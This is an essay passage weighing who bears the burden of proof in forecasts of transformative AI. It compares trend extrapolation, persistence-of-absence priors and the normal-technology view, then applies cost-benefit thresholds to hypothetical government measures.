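We can calculate the size of this burden. Evidence that is eight times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the claim's odds by eight. It would raise a claim's probability from 20% (odds of one to four) to 67% (odds of two to one). A positive result from a medical test that detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people is evidence of that strength.

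In 2021 Karnofsky gave his own odds for transformative AI, meaning AI that could automate all the work needed to speed up science and technology. He compared them with the central estimates for AGI from Davidson's report, which does not take into account how AI systems work.

| By | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Strength of evidence needed to get from one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
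| 2036 | 8% | Over 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky also makes the much bolder claim that there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. He thinks that if transformative AI arrives, there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these two 50% chances by a two-thirds chance that transformative AI arrives this century gives about 17%.

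The obvious objection to calling this the most important century is that there are many others. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, a given century has between a 1/1,000 and a 1/100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that the relevant event is the launch of a galaxy-wide civilisation, and that a 10% chance of a launch in the next hundred centuries averages 1/1,000 per century. Raising that to his estimate of 15% to 30% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430. He accepts that a burden of proof remains, but thinks the unusual features of the present reduce it. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history.

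Another starting point is economic growth, which has been a few percent a year worldwide for over two centuries and which transformative AI might raise to 100% or more. Karnofsky considers the size of that jump a reasonable objection, especially to forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But growth has mostly accelerated over the past several thousand years, and a model that extends the acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author warns that the model can't fully account for changes as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. Choosing between the past two hundred years and the past ten thousand is like choosing whether to date AI progress from 1956 or 2019.

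Karnofsky is less impressed by the argument that people have always overhyped AI. A review of old forecasts found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that expected human-level machines in the medium term. The reviews and reports he relies on here came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time, but most forecasts scored since 2021 underestimated AI progress, which supports his view.

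He also distrusts overly general rules. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that leads all of them to deny it would be dangerous. A defender of the rule could answer that it would still be right in 999 centuries out of a thousand. Whether one error matters more than 999 successes depends on the error's consequences, which the starting probability doesn't measure.

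### Who has to explain a break in the trend

In a debate, the person who departs from the record usually has to explain why. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, applies this to anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level. If they say they understand the process, he says they should present a model that covers data centre growth and algorithmic improvement, and explain where existing models, such as the AI Futures Project's, go wrong. If they treat AI as a mystery, he asks why they don't accept the persistence rule, under which the trend has only a 22% chance of ending within two years.

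Some sceptics have given reasons, as he asks. Ge and colleagues explained why they expected a plateau, but results from the next models contradicted their first curve within weeks. In 1995 Moore named the limit of conventional optics as an obstacle to smaller transistors, and he was wrong about where that limit lay. Giving a reason doesn't make a forecast correct, but it meets the duty to argue and lets other people check the reasoning.

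The persistence rule puts less pressure on sceptics than Alexander suggests. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 59% chance of ending within ten years, so a sceptic who expects AI progress to slow by 2036 is following it. Sceptics can also apply the rule to the seventy years without AGI, which makes AGI look decades away. Alexander's challenge works best against people who are sure the trend will end soon.

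A commenter on Astral Codex Ten splits the burden of proof between the two sides. Sceptics have to explain why progress should stop now, after AI has gone from simple chatbots to web search, longer reasoning and agents, while the AI companies have to keep producing the progress. This fairly describes who has work to do, but the companies' burden has no deadline, so if the next step is late, a believer can always say that it is still coming.

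### Who has to explain a change of mind

Someone who has moved from vague, long timelines to confident, short ones has also departed from a default. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, asks such people to set out their reasoning. He reconstructs it as follows:

1. AI systems are performing many new tasks.
2. They may do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks.
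3. Research already under way will soon produce systems that succeed on novel tasks too, because the range of tasks has kept expanding.

Tsvi asks what justifies the step to the last claim. He thinks a mind as capable as ours needs many ideas about how to learn. Evolution found these through an enormous search, and researchers have found few of them, so success on familiar tasks is weak evidence that the rest will follow.

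Demski first argued from a trend. GPT-1 wrote like a child in elementary school, GPT-3 like a high-school student, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Tsvi replied that stopping there wouldn't be odd, because these models learn from human-written text. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument.

He then gave a causal argument, that companies have twice found a way past the limits of their training method. In 2022 they began training models on human ratings, which let the models improve up to the quality that people can recognise, even if they can't produce it themselves. In 2024 they added training on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't depend on human judgement. He also argued that companies can keep trying after repeated failures, and that AI needs only the abilities that speed up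 AI research, because its other weaknesses can be fixed later.

The evidence since then partly supports each of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude makes it hard to maintain that AI can't do novel work where a computer can check the result. But models also designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, which fits Tsvi's doubt about progress elsewhere.

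We can also calculate the size of the change of mind. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and in 2026 gives it a 50% chance within ten. Both forecasts run to 2036. The odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so the evidence since 2021 must have been at least four times as likely if AGI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't. Fast progress would be evidence of exactly that strength for someone who was sure it would happen if AGI was coming by 2036 and gave it a 25% chance otherwise. Tsvi could reasonably reject the 25%, since systems might become very good at technical tasks for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence.

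Demski admits that his forecast depends on whom he has talked to last. His median date for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Tsvi, and less than ten years away after he talks to Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their huge effects. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. Someone can accept the description without accepting the prediction or the advice.

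The prediction depends mainly on how quickly people adopt new technology. Before a new ability affects the economy, companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, stress that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in occupations that had looked vulnerable.

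AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that adoption of advanced AI will be slow and that progress has strict speed limits. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* instead objects to the question being asked. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

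Treating AI as a normal technology places the burden of proof on anyone who predicts sudden change. But it assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, and the disagreement is largely about that assumption. Modest economic effects so far can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the effects of a new technology to start small.

### One claim under rival defaults

The claim that AI will do most remote work by the end of 2036 shows how much the choice of default matters.

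A forecaster who extends the trend in ability could start from the 40 hours, or one working week, that the best models reached on METR's test in November 2026. Suppose that to do most remote work, AI must complete projects that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. Reaching that level would take 5.6 more doublings, or three years at the slowest rate METR has fitted. OpenAI and Google measured horizons of roughly ten minutes on their own work. From there, it would take 13.6 doublings, or a little over seven years if those horizons grow at METR's slowest rate, which Naam doubts.

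The persistence rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 70% chance of lasting three more years and a 49% chance of lasting a little over seven. Even if the trend lasts, firms still have to adopt the technology, and they would have seven years to do so in the first case and less than three in the second. So even if the sceptics are wrong about what AI will be able to do, whether the claim comes true could depend on the speed of adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

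A forecaster who assumes that the absence will persist gets much lower figures. The persistence rule gives 12.5%, and Davidson's method gives 5% if trials are researcher-years or 2.6% if they are calendar years. These are chances of AGI, which is harder to achieve than AI that can do most remote work, so they are somewhat too low for this claim.

The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move each starting point up to 50% or down to 10%.

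| Default | Starting chance | Evidence needed to reach 50% | Evidence needed to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability trend, from METR's test | At most 70% | None | 21 |
| Ability trend, from company work | At most 49% | Almost none | 9 |
| Persistence of the absence since 1956 | 12.5% | 7 | 1.3 |
| Davidson's method, researcher-years | 5% | 19 | None |
| Davidson's method, calendar years | 2.6% | 37 | None |

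The burden of proof falls on the sceptic in the top two rows and on the believer in the others, although the facts are the same in every row. The top two figures are upper limits because they leave out slow adoption and the chance that even year-long tasks aren't enough.

Extrapolating past economic growth does not put a heavy burden of proof on people who believe this claim. Suppose remote work produces a quarter of world output, AI takes over half of it, and the displaced workers find equally productive jobs. World output would then rise by an eighth, which over ten years would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. That would be unusual, but far from the explosive growth in Karnofsky's scenario. The objection that economies don't change that fast is therefore much stronger against his claim than against this one.

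If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept growing at its 2025 rate for six more years, it would reach about $350 trillion, roughly three times current world output. Sceptics use calculations like this to argue that extrapolating a trend proves nothing without an explanation of what drives it.

They are right that this trend must slow before the end of 2031. But it would pass $3 trillion in 2028, and a company can't earn that much from AI unless AI is doing a lot of paid work. Predicting whether the slowdown will come before or after that point requires understanding its causes. However, the general principle goes too far, because Farmer and Lafond forecast technology costs without explaining them and could still estimate how large their errors would be.

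### A burden on confidence

Another position is that anyone who is confident, in either direction, carries the burden of proof. Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, and most are unsure of their own forecasts. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon, has given a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2028. His median is 2030, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

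Under this norm, a forecaster who can't choose between extrapolating the company-work trend and assuming the absence will persist might average the two forecasts and give the remote-work claim a 31% chance. Raising that to 90% takes evidence with a strength of about 20, and lowering it to 5% takes evidence with a strength of about 8, so confident believers and confident sceptics both need to support their positions.

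The average has no special authority, because it depends on which defaults are included. Including all five rows of the table would lower it to 28%, and including only the two trends would raise it to 60%. A forecaster who averages rival defaults has to choose which ones to include, just as someone who spreads probability evenly has to choose which possibilities to spread it over. Wide ranges are also hard to refute, as Gott's theatre forecasts were.

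### Norton's objection to universal defaults

Norton's objection to ignorance priors follows from a broader view, which he calls the material theory of induction. On this view, no general rule determines when we may infer from past cases to future ones, and each inference has to be justified by facts about its subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all samples do, because the samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't infer the same about all wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, but the chemical facts justify only the first.

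On this view, it is a mistake to ask who bears the burden of proof about trends in general, because no rule works for every subject. Someone who extends the time-horizon trend has to name the facts that make it dependable, such as companies' ability to keep increasing computing power. Someone who extends the absence of AGI has to explain why its absence in 1966 is good evidence about 2036.

A critic can object that we learned the facts about melting points by induction too, so the theory still has to explain what justified that earlier induction. The more pressing problem for forecasters is that they often lack the relevant facts about a new technology and can't always wait for them before making a decision. Hindcasts partly fill this gap, because the finding that most recorded technology costs keep falling is itself a fact about the subject. It gives some support to extending another cost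 trend, but much less to extending a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### When to act

Someone deciding whether to act needs more than a probability. Suppose an action costs C and, if the feared event happens, prevents a loss of L. Its expected benefit is the probability p times L, so the action pays when:

p > C/L

The table gives three invented measures that a government might take in case AI does most remote work by the end of 2036.

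| Measure | Cost | Loss it prevents | Chance needed | Defaults that favour acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw up an emergency plan | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% | All five |
| Expand retraining and benefits | $20 billion | $200 billion | 10% | Both ability trends and the persistence rule |
| Rebuild the tax system so that it depends less on wages | $300 billion | $1 trillion | 30% | Both ability trends |

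The government can draw up the plan without settling the dispute over defaults, because the plan is justified under every default. The dispute matters for the two larger measures, because the probability needed to justify them lies between the rival estimates. Ability trends give only upper limits, though, so a government that expects slow adoption might decide against the tax change.

Who bears the burden can also depend on the decision, even when the trend data are the same. An investor who buys AI shares loses money if progress stops, so the investor needs reasons to think the trend will continue. A regulator who makes no preparations is in trouble if progress continues, so the regulator needs reasons to think it will stop.

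This also answers a common complaint about people who warn of AI disaster. On Astral Codex Ten, one commenter accuses them of arguing that even a 10% or 25% chance is too high while living as though disaster were nearly certain. Another replies that someone who believes the chance is 90% can honestly argue for a policy by saying it is at least 10%, if 10% is enough to justify the policy. The reply is correct, but it does not justify decisions that depend on the higher figure, such as giving up a career.

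### Very large losses

The C/L threshold becomes troubling when L is enormous. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, human extinction is a loss of $8 quadrillion. A $1 trillion measure that prevented extinction would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction without it exceeded one in 8,000. Counting future generations would lower the threshold much further, until almost any cost seemed justified.

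*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues without such extreme figures that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that humanity might not survive it for long. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that the chance in any single decade is far below 1%, and that little evidence raises it. Yet if the chance were one in a thousand and extinction would certainly follow, the trillion-dollar measure would still be worth its cost. With losses that large, the argument depends almost entirely on L. Nobody has enough comparable cases to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in 100,000.

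A large loss doesn't automatically favour precaution, however. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of disaster by a, but its side effects raise that chance by b. It pays when:

(a − b) × L > C

As L grows, the cost C stops mattering, and the decision depends on whether a is larger than b. For example, concentrating advanced AI in a few government-approved companies might prevent some accidents but also make it easier to seize power. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous should therefore care more about estimating a restriction's side effects correctly, and can't assume that every restriction is safe.

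Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that some proposed restrictions would probably raise the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objects that this claim is uncertain too. If forecasts are unreliable and there are no good reference classes, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make things worse. He accepts that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and doesn't claim that restricting AI is clearly right either.

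### The costs of precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments should use such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they warn that putting numbers on speculation gives it unearned authority. They also point out that governments have to set priorities and spend little time on the risk of alien invasion. These are good reasons not to base a law on someone's estimate of 7%. But a government that rejects a measure worth taking at a 10% risk is still acting as if the risk were below 10%, or as if the measure wouldn't work, even if it never publishes a probability.

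In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a government should need stronger justification for a measure that restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet happened, burdens companies that wouldn't themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that controlling nuclear weapons has involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rival states can catch up within months. They prefer to make society more resilient by spreading defences widely, so that protection doesn't depend on any single control.

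A measure may also target the wrong problem. A review of the 2025 essay in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, describes the argument that preparations made now for superintelligence will prove misdirected. In the formula, this risk lowers the loss a measure can be expected to prevent. If the retraining programme above has only a one-in-five chance of suiting the jobs people lose, the probability needed to justify it rises from 10% to 50%. The emergency plan would still be justified at 2.5%.

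But waiting also has drawbacks. Retraining programmes take years to set up, so a government that waits for clear evidence of mass job losses will start them after the losses have begun. Governments should therefore compare acting now with acting later on better information. Research, monitoring and plans that a government can cancel often do well in this comparison, because they cost little and leave the larger decision open.

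### What evidence can decide

The forecasts scored since 2021 support putting the burden of proof on anyone who expects a well-established AI trend to stop within a year. Nobody has scored a ten-year AI forecast, so those results don't support putting the burden on someone who doubts that the trend will last that long. Testing Davidson's method and the persistence rule on lists fixed in advance would show whether a claim like the one about remote work should start with a probability nearer to 3% or 13%. Records of how quickly firms adopted earlier technologies would help estimate how much delay to expect.

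The burden of proof is partly a convention, like the rule that the prosecution speaks first. A group of forecasters could still test whether requiring a reason for every departure from the trend makes them more accurate. Armstrong, Green and Graefe's conservative guidelines are the closest existing evidence, though they concern how to make forecasts, not who should speak first in a debate.

Evidence can also narrow the estimates of p, C, and how well a measure would work, but it can't determine how much to value people who don't yet exist, or whether wrongly restricting a useful technology is worse than wrongly permitting a dangerous one. Two governments could therefore accept the same 12.5% chance and the same list of consequences and still reasonably disagree about whether to act or wait.
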